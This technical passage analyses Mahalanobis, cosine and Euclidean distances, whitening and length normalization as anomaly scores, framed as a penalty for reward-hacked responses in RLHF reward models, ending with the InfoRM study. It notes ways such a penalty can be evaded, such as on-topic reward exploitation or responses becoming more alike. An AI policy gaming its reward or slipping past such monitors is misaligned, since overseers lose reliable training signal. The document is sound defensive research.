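Euclidean distance after whitening equals Mahalanobis distance before it. To prove this, let W be any matrix that whitens the centered reference set. Whitened data have covariance WΣWᵀ, so

WΣWᵀ = I

W must be invertible, because the identity matrix on the right has full rank. Multiplying by the inverses of W and Wᵀ gives Σ = W⁻¹(Wᵀ)⁻¹ = (WᵀW)⁻¹, and therefore WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The squared length of a whitened embedding is then

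‖W(h − μ)‖² = (h − μ)ᵀ WᵀW (h − μ) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) = D²

The same steps work for the difference between two embeddings, so a nearest-neighbor search on whitened embeddings uses Mahalanobis distances between points. These distances depend on W only through WᵀW, so they are identical for PCA and ZCA whitening. Cosines are also identical, because the two whitenings differ only by a rotation, which preserves angles.

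The Mahalanobis distance is also unchanged by any invertible affine map, meaning multiplication by an invertible matrix M followed by the addition of a constant vector c. If y = Mh + c, the reference set's new mean is Mμ + c and its new covariance is MΣMᵀ. The new squared distance is

(h − μ)ᵀ Mᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ M (h − μ) = (h − μ)ᵀ Mᵀ (Mᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ M⁻¹ M (h − μ) = D²

Centering, standardizing and whitening are all maps of this kind. Applying any of them before computing a Mahalanobis distance doesn't change the distance, provided the mean and covariance come from the transformed reference set. The learned scaling at the end of a transformer multiplies each coordinate by a constant, so it doesn't change the distance either, unless one of the constants is zero. The proof doesn't cover length normalization, because it divides each embedding by its own length, which varies between embeddings.

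| Correction | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
| Standardizing | Changes | Changes | Unchanged |
| Removing top components | Changes | Changes | Loses the removed directions |
| PCA or ZCA whitening | Becomes the Mahalanobis distance | Changes | Unchanged |

The Euclidean column applies to both the distance to the mean and the distance to the k-th neighbor. The last column also applies to rankings by Gaussian density.

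Removing components usually changes the Mahalanobis distance very little. The squared distance D², averaged over the reference set, equals the number of coordinates d, because each eigenvector contributes exactly 1. Deleting ten of 4,096 directions therefore removes about 0.2 percent of the average D², even if those ten account for nearly all of the average squared Euclidean distance.

### How small variances take over

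The four scores below put the three example responses in four different orders.

| Score | A | B | C | Farthest to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the mean | 20 | 6 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| Cosine distance to the mean | 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0000005 | B, C, A |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 6 | 10 | C, B, A |
| Mahalanobis distance with 0.01 added to every variance | 2.0 | 5.97 | 0.995 | B, A, C |

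C is only 0.1 from the mean, but that is ten standard deviations in the fourth coordinate. Whitening divides differences in the first coordinate by 10 and multiplies differences in the fourth by 100.

In real embeddings, most directions can be like the fourth coordinate. Two of the 4,096 directions in Qwen3-8B's middle layers dominate Euclidean distance. The other 4,094 hold at most 2 percent of the variance but contribute 99.95 percent of the average D². A Mahalanobis score on these embeddings would mostly measure variation that barely affects a Euclidean score.

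The usual protection is to add a constant ε to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix, which is known as regularization. With ε = 0.01, the fourth coordinate's standard deviation rises from 0.01 to about 0.1 and C's distance falls from 10 to about 1, while A and B hardly move. The choice of ε can matter more than the choice of score. In the example, changing ε alone produces all four orders:

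| ε | Farthest to nearest |
|---|---|
| Below 0.00018 | C, B, A |
| 0.00018 to 0.0024 | B, C, A |
| 0.0024 to 8.8 | B, A, C |
| Above 8.8 | A, B, C |

As ε grows, the ranking approaches the Euclidean one, because the added constant swamps the differences between the variances.

Regularization also breaks the invariance proved above. If we standardize the example first, every variance becomes 1, and adding 0.01 gives distances of 1.99, 5.97 and 9.95, so C is the farthest again. A published value of ε therefore means little without the scale of the embeddings it was used on.

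An alternative is to drop the directions with the smallest variance and whiten the rest. Keeping three of the four directions gives distances of 2, 6 and 0, so C becomes indistinguishable from the mean.

### Which order suits a reward penalty

Which response should get the largest penalty depends on which coordinates the reward uses. Suppose the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the first coordinate. B and C then get the same reward as an embedding at the mean, and their positions add no error. Only A moves the reward away from its usual values, so A should get the largest penalty. Of the four scores, only Euclidean distance ranks A first.

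If both rewards depend only on the second coordinate, B should get the largest penalty. Cosine distance and the regularized Mahalanobis distance both rank B first. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranks C first, which would be correct if only the fourth coordinate mattered. None of these scores uses the reward's weights w, so each gives the same ranking in both cases.

There is still a good argument for the Mahalanobis distance when nobody knows which coordinates matter. Suppose developers fit w and b by least squares to n numerical ratings, each with noise of variance s². The variance of the predicted reward at h is then

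s²(1 + D²) / n

This is 5s²/n for A, 37s²/n for B and 101s²/n for C. The prediction for C is the most uncertain because the data hardly constrain the weight of a coordinate that barely varies. Reward models learn from choices between pairs instead of ratings, so the relevant covariance is that of the differences between paired embeddings. Training also changes the layers that produce h, so the formula is only a rough guide for reward models.

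The same argument gives ε a meaning. For C's displacement of 0.1 to cause as much error as B's displacement of 6, the error in the fourth weight would have to be 60 times the error in the second. Someone who thinks such large weights are implausible can assume in advance that each weight has mean 0 and variance t². The uncertainty along each direction then depends on its variance plus

ε = s² / (nt²)

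With more data or noisier prior beliefs about the weights, ε gets smaller and the score gets closer to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Low-variance directions can also help detect unfamiliar inputs without mattering for the task. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* describes an image classifier that reached 94.1 percent accuracy using only the first 9 principal components of its features, but 20.5 percent using components 10 to 512. Anomalous images varied more than familiar ones even along the low-variance components. If reward models behave the same way, a Mahalanobis penalty could correctly flag a response as unusual but mark it down for a difference that doesn't affect its reward.

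Dropping low-variance directions helps in some applications. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) used whitened Llama-2-7B embeddings to choose training examples. Keeping 768 dimensions worked best among seven settings between 128 and the full 4,096.

### Removing dominant directions from nineteen encoders

The clearest evidence for removing top components comes from Parupudi's tests on 19 encoders. Parupudi called nine of them crowded because a single coordinate held more than 1 percent of the variance. On these nine, cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.324 with the reference labels. Removing the top component raised the average to 0.364, and removing the top ten raised it to 0.417. The best alternative measure's advantage over cosine shrank by 38 percent with one component removed and by 87 percent with ten removed.

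As a control, Parupudi also removed ten random directions, which reduced the advantage of the alternatives only from 0.055 to 0.049. GPT-2, the most crowded encoder, had 41 percent of its variance in one coordinate. Removing its top ten directions reduced the alternatives' advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, but removing ten random ones raised it to 0.21.

On the ten well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014 on average, presumably because those directions carried useful information. Even after removal, the crowded encoders had lower correlations than the well-spread ones, which averaged 0.602.

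A high mean cosine was a poor predictor of which encoders needed the correction. E5-large had a mean cosine of 0.70 but only 0.2 percent of its variance in the top coordinate, so it was one of the well-spread encoders. Qwen2.5-7B had a lower mean cosine of 0.57 but 15 percent of its variance in the top coordinate, and the best alternative improved its correlation by 0.067.

The Qwen result matters for reward models because Parupudi used the last token's hidden state, which reward models usually use too. If all coordinates had equal shares, each would have about 0.03 percent, but the top coordinate has more than 500 times that. This is direct evidence that a rogue dimension can distort Euclidean distances between last-token embeddings, at least before preference training.

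### Whitening sentence embeddings

Interest in whitening transformer embeddings grew after two papers in 2021. *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, by Su, Cao and colleagues, compared BERT's cosine similarities with human ratings of sentence similarity. On the main benchmark, whitening raised the rank correlation from 0.590 to 0.682 when the mean and covariance came from a separate collection of sentences, and to 0.713 when they came from the benchmark's own sentences. The other paper, *WhiteningBERT*, used the same transformation.

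Whitening helped less, or hurt, in other tests. On another dataset, SICK-R, the correlation fell from 0.638 to 0.636 when the mean and covariance came from the separate collection, and to 0.606 when they came from the dataset's own sentences. For Sentence-BERT, which is already fine-tuned to compare sentences, whitening with the separate collection raised the main benchmark's correlation only from 0.776 to 0.787. Whitening can therefore improve or worsen the same embeddings, depending on where the mean and covariance come from. For a reward penalty, they should come from the familiar responses, because computing them from the new candidates would make whatever the policy now writes look normal.

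*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) tested ZCA whitening on a task that used cosine similarity to find the English translations of sentences in 36 languages.

| Model | Mean cosine before whitening | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 50.4% | 70.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.73 | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | 0.35 | 85.2% | 87.4% |

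Zeroing XLM-R's 18 largest coordinates raised its accuracy to 60.1 percent, which was about half the gain from whitening. Much of the distortion therefore lay outside the most obvious rogue dimensions.

Sentence-BERT, the most isotropic of the three, gained the least in absolute terms, partly because it had fewer errors to correct. Whitening removed 15 percent of its errors, compared with 12 percent of multilingual BERT's. But whitening also slightly lowered Sentence-BERT's agreement with human similarity ratings in all four cross-lingual tests, in one case from 0.772 to 0.745. Whitening seems to offer little, and can do some harm, when embeddings are already fairly isotropic.

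### Hallucination types and bias tests

In *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, Korun (2026) used whitening to try to distinguish three kinds of false or incoherent text from the smallest version of GPT-2. The prompts gave too little context, invited the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, or asked about things outside the model's knowledge. Korun computed the mean and covariance of about 2,400 hidden states from other prompts, kept the top 256 of 768 components, with ε = 0.00001, and grouped the whitened states into 40 clusters.

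Before whitening, a typical hidden state had a cosine of about 0.993 with its closest cluster center, which left almost no room for differences between prompts. After whitening, the average cosine was 0.180 for ambiguous prompts, 0.172 for vague ones and 0.168 for prompts outside the model's knowledge. Ambiguous prompts had a higher average than prompts outside the model's knowledge in all 20 runs, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8 after correction for multiple comparisons.

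The length of the whitened vector did worse, separating pairs of types in only 5 to 10 percent of runs. By the identity proved above, this length is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean, apart from the small ε and the dropped components. The three types were therefore probably about equally far from the mean along the components that Korun kept. Korun instead attributes the result to whitening eliminating information about magnitude, but the length still varies from one hidden state to another.

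The dropped components may have contained the stronger signal. In a separate analysis, Korun whitened only the last 256 components, which hold less than 0.1 percent of the variance. The length of the resulting vector separated ambiguous prompts from those outside the model's knowledge in 90 percent of runs. However, this analysis used only 15 prompts of each type. At that sample size, another measure, based on entropy, had also reached significance in 90 percent of runs, but this fell to 5 percent with 30 prompts of each type. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds had not revealed the problem, because every run used the same prompts.

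Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, applied ZCA whitening (ε = 0.001) to the embeddings used in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT uses cosine similarity to test, for example, whether names of flowers are closer to pleasant words than names of insects are. Ono and colleagues ran ten such tests on each of seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening and 10 gained it.

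There is no independent measure of each model's bias to check whether the original or whitened embeddings are right, but some results favor whitening. GPT-2's original embeddings associated pleasant words more with weapons than with musical instruments, with an effect size of −0.87. Whitening changed the effect size to 1.05, which agrees with the association usually found in people. It also raised GPT-2's correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.263 to 0.620 on one benchmark and from 0.097 to 0.411 on another.

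Whitening had a less consistent effect on sentence similarity. GPT-2's correlation rose from 0.428 to 0.596, but BERT's fell from 0.633 to 0.578. The correlation also fell, from 0.840 to 0.786, for a version of BERT that training had already made more isotropic. The mean cosine after whitening was between 0.001 and 0.002 in all three models, so whitening can bring the mean cosine near zero without making distances more meaningful.

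### Why whitening can hurt classification

In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) found that whitening made classification worse for all eight models they tested. They trained simple classifiers on sentence embeddings from seven datasets, for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset, and it fell most for the models whose embeddings had the most dimensions.

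| Model | Coordinates | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 1,536 | 84.5% | 77.3% |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.5% | 66.2% |

The accuracies after whitening are averages over five variants, including PCA and ZCA. Since the variants differ only by a rotation, trying all five does little to rule out a problem with whitening itself.

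Full whitening is invertible, so a linear classifier could in principle undo it. The harm must arise when the classifier learns from limited data. Whitening makes noise in low-variance directions as large as the useful differences elsewhere, which makes the noise easier to fit. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) argues more generally that whitening can reduce or prevent generalization to new data.

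Small samples probably made the losses worse. The datasets had between 1,513 and 10,664 examples, which is few for estimating the covariance of 4,096 coordinates. When there are fewer embeddings than coordinates, exact whitening typically makes all the embeddings equally far apart. On a dataset with 3,777 examples, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 60.8 percent.

A distance penalty wouldn't reduce a reward model's accuracy in this way, because developers can compute u from a whitened copy of the embedding and r from the original. But poorly estimated small variances would still affect the penalty. If the reference set underestimates the variance in some direction, ordinary new responses will look too far away in that direction, and the Mahalanobis distance adds up such errors over thousands of directions.

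## Mahalanobis scores and the effect of vector length

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for unequal variances, but it can still make an unfamiliar input look very familiar merely because its embedding is short. In image classifiers, dividing every embedding by its length before fitting the mean and covariance usually fixes this. The benefit for a reward model depends on how much its embeddings vary in length and whether length helps identify unreliable rewards.

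### The chi-squared prediction

If the reference embeddings are Gaussian, whitening turns them into d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance D² is the sum of their squares, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so D² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 128, the mean is 128, the standard deviation is 16, and only 1 percent of familiar embeddings should exceed about 168. For d = 4,096, the mean is 4,096, the standard deviation is about 91, and the 1 percent threshold is about 4,310.

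D² averages d over the reference set whatever the data look like, so only its spread and tail can be used to check the Gaussian assumption. Heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a Gaussian has, make the prediction wrong. Suppose half of the embeddings have variance 0.5 in every direction and the other half have variance 1.5. The overall covariance is still the identity matrix, and each coordinate on its own looks nearly Gaussian. But with d = 128, D² clusters around 64 for the first half and 192 for the second, and its overall standard deviation is 66 instead of the 16 expected for Gaussian data. About 42 percent of familiar embeddings exceed the cutoff that only 1 percent should exceed.

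If the reference set contains several clusters, D² can be too low for responses outside them, and a histogram of D² may not reveal the error. For example, if two round clusters with variance 1 are centered at −10 and 10 along one axis, a single Gaussian fitted to both has variance 101 along that axis. A response at 20 is ten standard deviations from the nearer cluster, but its position on the axis adds only 400/101, or about 4, to D². A position of 0, in the empty gap between the clusters, adds nothing, while the positions of cluster members add about 1 each. With 128 coordinates, D² still has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of about 16 over the reference set, as it would for a single Gaussian cluster.

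The chi-squared formula also doesn't account for errors in the estimated covariance, which make new familiar responses look too far away. With 10,000 Gaussian reference embeddings and 4,096 coordinates, D² averages about 6,940 for new embeddings from the same distribution. With 546,000 reference embeddings, it averages 4,127. A cutoff set from held-out familiar responses is therefore safer than one set from the formula.

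*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) avoids the formula by rescaling distances so that the 5th percentile of the training distances becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. This suits a detector, but in a reward penalty it would give every response beyond the 95th percentile the same u.

### Why short embeddings look familiar

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced many failures of the Mahalanobis score to vector length in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual score for classifiers fits a mean to each class and one covariance shared by all classes, then takes the distance to the nearest class mean. It assumes that the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

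When embeddings follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the variance is spread over many directions, their squared lengths stay close to ‖μ‖² + tr Σ. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the lengths varied far more than they would under such a Gaussian, both within classes and between them. Longer embeddings also had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the images were familiar.

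To test the effect directly, Müller and Hein rescaled only the embeddings of unfamiliar images. They set the detector's threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images. The detector rejected every unfamiliar image when they doubled the embeddings' length and accepted every one when they halved it, and it also accepted the zero vector.

A short calculation with a single mean shows how this can happen. If we multiply a familiar embedding by s, its average squared distance becomes

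average D² = (1 − s)²M² + s²d

where M² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin to the mean. The first term grows as the embedding moves toward the origin, but the second shrinks because the deviations from the mean get smaller. With d = 128 and M = 4, ordinary embeddings average 128, half-length ones 36 and double-length ones 528. The zero vector scores 16.

Let M² be the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean embedding to the zero vector, and d the number of dimensions. When M² is less than d, the zero vector scores as more familiar than an average embedding. When M² is much larger than d, as in a tight cone with equal variances, halving an embedding's length raises its score. A detector could reject unusually low distances as well as high ones. With 128 dimensions, a squared distance D² of 36 is nearly six standard deviations below the average of 128. A penalty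 that rises with D² would be smallest for embeddings with such low distances.

### Mahalanobis++ on 44 image models

The remedy is to replace every embedding by

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

and then compute the means, covariance and distances as usual. Müller and Hein call this Mahalanobis++. They tested it on 44 public ImageNet models without retraining them, using five sets of unfamiliar images. One of the five, NINCO, contains only images that people have checked to make sure they don't show an ImageNet class.

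| Test | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95, average of 44 models on five datasets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| FPR95, average of 44 models on NINCO | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| FPR95, SwinV2-B on NINCO | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Failed noise tests, SwinV2-B | 10 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Nearest-neighbor distance averaged 48.9% on the five datasets. The noise tests use synthetic images, such as plain black ones, that should be easy to recognize as unfamiliar. These images tend to produce small activations and therefore short embeddings. A detector fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images.

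One model, a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) trained with a contrastive loss, accounts for 1.2 points of the 7.6-point average improvement. Its false-positive rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. But the average rate fell for 41 of the 44 models.

Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with the augreg recipe, whose rates rose after normalization from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. Their embeddings already had nearly constant lengths and light tails, and length didn't correlate with the score, so normalization had little to correct. Another model, fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint with different settings, had widely varying lengths, and normalization cut its rate from 54.2% to 38.2%. Fine-tuning alone can therefore create the problem, so the lengths in a base language model are a poor guide to those in a reward model trained from it.

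The third exception was an ordinary ResNet-50, whose rate rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Normalization lowered its rate from 75.5% to 65.4% on datasets that resemble ImageNet but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on those that differ more. Vector length probably helped to detect the more obviously unfamiliar images.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, therefore made the amount of normalization adjustable:

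h′ = h / ‖h‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and β = 1 normalizes it fully. Across 12 vision transformers, the average false-positive rate was 37.2% with β = 0 and 36.0% with β = 1. Choosing β for each model from the geometry of familiar images alone lowered it to 35.3%. The best value varied widely between models and datasets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Full normalization made detection worse by about 3 percentage points for two of the 12 models. The average gain was much smaller than in Müller and Hein's tests, which shows how much the benefit depends on the choice of models.

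### What length normalization changes

Unlike centering, standardizing and whitening, length normalization can change a Mahalanobis distance, because it isn't an invertible affine map. For example, it sends (1, 0) and (3, 0) to the same point, so it can't be inverted. If all embeddings have the same length, though, it only divides them by a constant, which leaves the distance unchanged.

Normalization doesn't change cosine similarities, so rogue dimensions dominate them as before. They also dominate Euclidean distances between normalized embeddings, because

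‖x̂ − ŷ‖² = 2 − 2cos(x, y)

Ranking neighbors by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity. In Mahalanobis++, only the whitening step limits the influence of rogue dimensions.

Normalization also removes any warning sign in a vector's length. If doubling the length of h raises w·h from 3 to 6, a score based on normalized embeddings still gives both versions of h the same penalty.

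Normalizing embeddings that lie in a tight cone leaves almost no variance along their mean direction. An embedding at a small angle θ to the mean has a component of cos θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2 along it, so moderate changes in angle barely change that component. For example, normalized Gaussian embeddings with a mean cosine of 0.99 and equal variances in all directions perpendicular to the mean have a total variance of 0.01. Their variance along the mean is about 200 times smaller than in a typical perpendicular direction, so the inverse covariance weights squared displacements along the mean about 200 times as heavily.

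Regularization limits this effect, but ε has to suit the scale of the normalized embeddings. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) normalizes the embeddings of an image classifier and uses ε = 0.00001. In the cone example with 4,096 coordinates, that ε would be about four times the typical perpendicular variance of 0.0000024, and would move the score most of the way back toward an ordinary Euclidean distance.

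### Normalizing before or after whitening

The order of the steps matters because normalization isn't affine. The earlier four-coordinate example illustrates the difference. Its reference set has mean (100, 0, 0, 0) and standard deviations 10, 1, 1 and 0.01, and its three responses are A = (120, 0, 0, 0), B = (100, 6, 0, 0) and C = (100, 0, 0, 0.1). If the coordinates are Gaussian, the distances to the mean are approximately:

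| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance without normalization | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Normalize, then compute the Mahalanobis distance | 1.0 | 16.8 | 9.9 |
| Center, normalize, then compute the Mahalanobis distance | 1.1 | 3.8 | 260 |
| Whiten, then normalize | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mahalanobis++ normalizes the embeddings first. A differs from the mean only in length, so it becomes one of the most ordinary embeddings. B becomes the most unusual, mainly because the variance in the direction of the mean is low. Its first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.998 after normalization, a drop of nearly 16 standard deviations.

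Centering first removes the cone but then discards the size of each deviation. Janiak and colleagues give a factorization that makes this clear:

D² = ‖h − μ‖² × W

W is the average of 1/ℓⱼ over the eigenvectors, weighted by each one's share of the squared deviation. Normalizing a centered embedding sets the first factor to 1, so only the direction of the deviation matters. C's deviation has length 0.1, but C is 260 standard deviations away because familiar embeddings almost never deviate in that direction.

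Normalizing embeddings after whitening removes all differences in their distance to the mean. The length of a whitened embedding is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, so setting all lengths to 1 puts every response at distance 1. This order still works for finding nearest neighbors, because it ranks them by cosine similarity between whitened embeddings. A penalty based on distance to the mean requires normalizing before whitening.

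### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Random variation across thousands of ordinary directions can hide an unusual displacement in one. If unfamiliar embeddings have the same Gaussian distribution as familiar ones, except that their mean is shifted by five standard deviations along one direction, their average D² increases by 25. The AUROC for separating the two groups by D² is then about 0.84 with 128 coordinates and 0.58 with 4,096.

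Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this problem in an image classifier. Only the 120 directions with the greatest variance separated familiar from unfamiliar images, and the remaining directions swamped them. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background score:

relative D² = D² to the nearest class − D² to all the data

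The background Gaussian has the mean and covariance of all the training data, regardless of class. Subtracting its Mahalanobis score from the class Gaussian's score gives, up to a constant, −2 times the log of the ratio of the class density to the background density. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians agree, so their terms cancel for each embedding. Using this difference as the score raised the AUROC for the image classifier from 0.75 to 0.81.

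The gain was larger for a pretrained BERT separating ordinary assistant requests from out-of-scope ones, where the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the ordinary requests, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.979 for the standard distance and 0.976 for the relative one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the directions that don't distinguish the groups. In Müller and Hein's tests, the relative distance had an average false-positive rate of 41.8% without normalization and 38.9% with it. The standard distance on normalized embeddings did better.

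A reward model has no classes, and treating the whole reference set as one class makes the two terms identical, so their difference is always zero. Developers would need to either cluster the reference set or fit the background to a separate, broader collection of text, as the summarization study described earlier did.

When the background comes from the same dataset, the overall variance in any direction is at least as large as the variance within classes, so the relative distance eventually grows as an embedding moves away from the data. A separate background can have a smaller variance than the reference set, which can make the relative distance shrink instead. For example, if the reference set's variance in some direction is 4 and the background's is 1, with equal means, a displacement of x in that direction changes the score by x²/4 − x² = −0.75x², so a response is scored as more familiar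 the farther it moves.

### Nearest neighbors on normalized embeddings

Vector length can also confound nearest-neighbor distances. For example, two familiar embeddings of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart, but an unfamiliar embedding of length 2 at 80 degrees from one of them is slightly closer to it, at a distance of 9.9. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images had longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones in an ImageNet model, and that normalizing the embeddings lowered the false-positive rate of the k-th-neighbor score by 61 percentage points.

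Their nearest-neighbor score also did much better than Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet:

| Model | Mahalanobis FPR95 | Nearest-neighbor FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 63.2% | 38.0% |

Normalization doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the Mahalanobis method that Sun and colleagues used for the contrastive model also normalizes the embeddings. They attribute the advantage on that model to the large number of classes and the complexity of the data, which make the Gaussian assumption less realistic. Their own method can also run with little computation, since searching a random 1% of the training images raised the contrastive model's false-positive rate only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

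Müller and Hein got the opposite result, with Mahalanobis++ beating nearest neighbors on average for each of their 44 models. They tested newer models and mostly different sets of unfamiliar images, so neither score is best in general. Any hubs that remain after normalization can also still affect nearest-neighbor scores.

### Tests on language-model hidden states

With language models, distance scores can rank unfamiliar texts as more familiar than the reference texts. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested two such scores on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. One is a Mahalanobis distance computed from nine numbers that summarize how hidden states change from layer to layer. The other averages the final-layer states over all tokens and measures the cosine distance from that average to ten neighbors. The reference sets contained 200 to 250 ordinary texts. Saghir compared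 texts of similar length. This control is essential because another score's AUROC for detecting spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 once length was matched.

| Unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbor AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chats | 0.457 | 0.302 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.444 | 0.486 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.657 | 0.584 |
| Spam messages | 0.742 | 0.891 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is backward. For toxic chats and hateful tweets, the nine numbers did contain useful information, since a linear classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.656 and 0.644. The unfamiliar groups' centers were also farther from the reference mean, but their members were less spread out. The average squared distance of a group G is

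average D² = (μ_G − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ_G − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_G)

where μ_G and Σ_G are the group's mean and covariance. For hateful tweets, the farther center added 0.38 compared with familiar tweets, while the tighter spread subtracted 2.08. When Saghir artificially gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. Doing the same for spam, which was more spread out than ordinary messages, lowered it from 0.742 to 0.636.

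Spread matters even more when the score uses the full embedding. With 4,096 coordinates, reducing a group's variance by 5 percent in every direction lowers its average D² by about 205. The group's center would have to be more than 14 standard deviations from the reference mean to offset that. If optimization makes a policy's responses more alike, a Mahalanobis penalty could fall even as the responses move away from that mean.

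Length normalization helped only a little in Saghir's experiments. On toxic comments from another dataset, centering and normalizing the nine features before fitting the covariance raised the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.521. The 95% confidence interval for the higher score, 0.497 to 0.545, includes chance (0.5). The choice of ε mattered more on jailbreak prompts, where the AUROC fell from 0.660 to 0.480 as ε rose from 0.0001 to 1.

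Changes of topic were easier to detect. The nearest-neighbor score separated world news from sports news with an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.681 for the Mahalanobis score. But neither score exceeded 0.58 when distinguishing bank customers' requests by intent. A distance penalty may therefore detect responses that change the subject but miss those that exploit the reward while staying on topic.

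Researchers also disagree about which directions to use. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) standardizes the layer-to-layer changes in the last token's hidden state, because the clearest signs of misbehavior appear in coordinates that normally vary little. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried both the full Mahalanobis distance and a version restricted to the top principal components.

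*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses distance scores as baselines for finding human preference labels biased toward long or sycophantic responses. It normalizes the activations before computing nearest-neighbor distances, then chooses the layer and number of neighbors that give the highest AUROC. That choice requires knowing which labels are biased, so the baselines have an advantage that a penalty on new responses wouldn't have.

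The image results apply only partly to reward models. The algebra relating vector length to the score holds for any embeddings, but Müller and Hein's explanation relies partly on classes with different lengths and variances, and a reward model's reference set has no labeled classes. Many reward models also already normalize the length of the final hidden state. The learned scaling that follows normally leaves Mahalanobis distances unchanged, so the ordinary score on such a model is already the Mahalanobis++ score of the hidden state before the final normalization.

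This built-in normalization may not be enough. Standard vision transformers also normalize their final hidden states, but the lengths of these states often varied widely after the learned scaling, and normalizing again usually improved detection. To check a particular reward model, developers can measure how much the lengths vary, then test whether they correlate with D² on held-out familiar responses and whether the standard deviation of D² is close to √(2d).

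## Three distances compared in an information-bottleneck reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that in their reward model, InfoRM, Mahalanobis distance separated reward-hacked responses from normal ones, while Euclidean and cosine distances did not. InfoRM compresses each embedding into a short vector before scoring it. They argue that outliers reliably indicate hacking only in this compressed space, but they don't report testing a corrected version of the ordinary embedding.

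### The bottleneck

An information bottleneck is a layer trained to keep whatever helps predict a label and to discard everything else about the input. In InfoRM, an encoder turns the final hidden state into a vector of means m(x) and a vector of standard deviations σ(x), where x is the prompt with its response. The compressed representation, called the latent vector, is

s = m(x) + σ(x)ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each coordinate. A small network called the decoder then computes the reward from s. Miao and colleagues chose between 128 and 256 latent coordinates, whereas the hidden state of Llama2-7B has 4,096.

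Training rewards the network for predicting the recorded preferences and subtracts β times a KL term for each response:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (mⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

This term is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Then s is pure noise and holds no information about the response. A coordinate moves away from this state only if that improves the predictions enough to offset the increase in this term.

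Averaged over all responses, the KL term splits exactly into two parts:

average KL = I(X; S) + KL(p(s) ‖ N(0, I))

The penalty has two parts. The mutual information I(X; S) measures how much information the latent vector contains about the input, and the other part measures how far the overall distribution of latent vectors is from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Because this single penalty both removes information and makes the geometry more regular, it is hard to tell which effect makes hacked responses stand out.

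Miao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on ShareGPT conversations to get a starting policy from each. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, then ran reinforcement learning on prompts from both collections in equal numbers. The reference set consists of the starting policy's responses, so a response's distance from it may differ from its distance from the preference data used to train the reward model.

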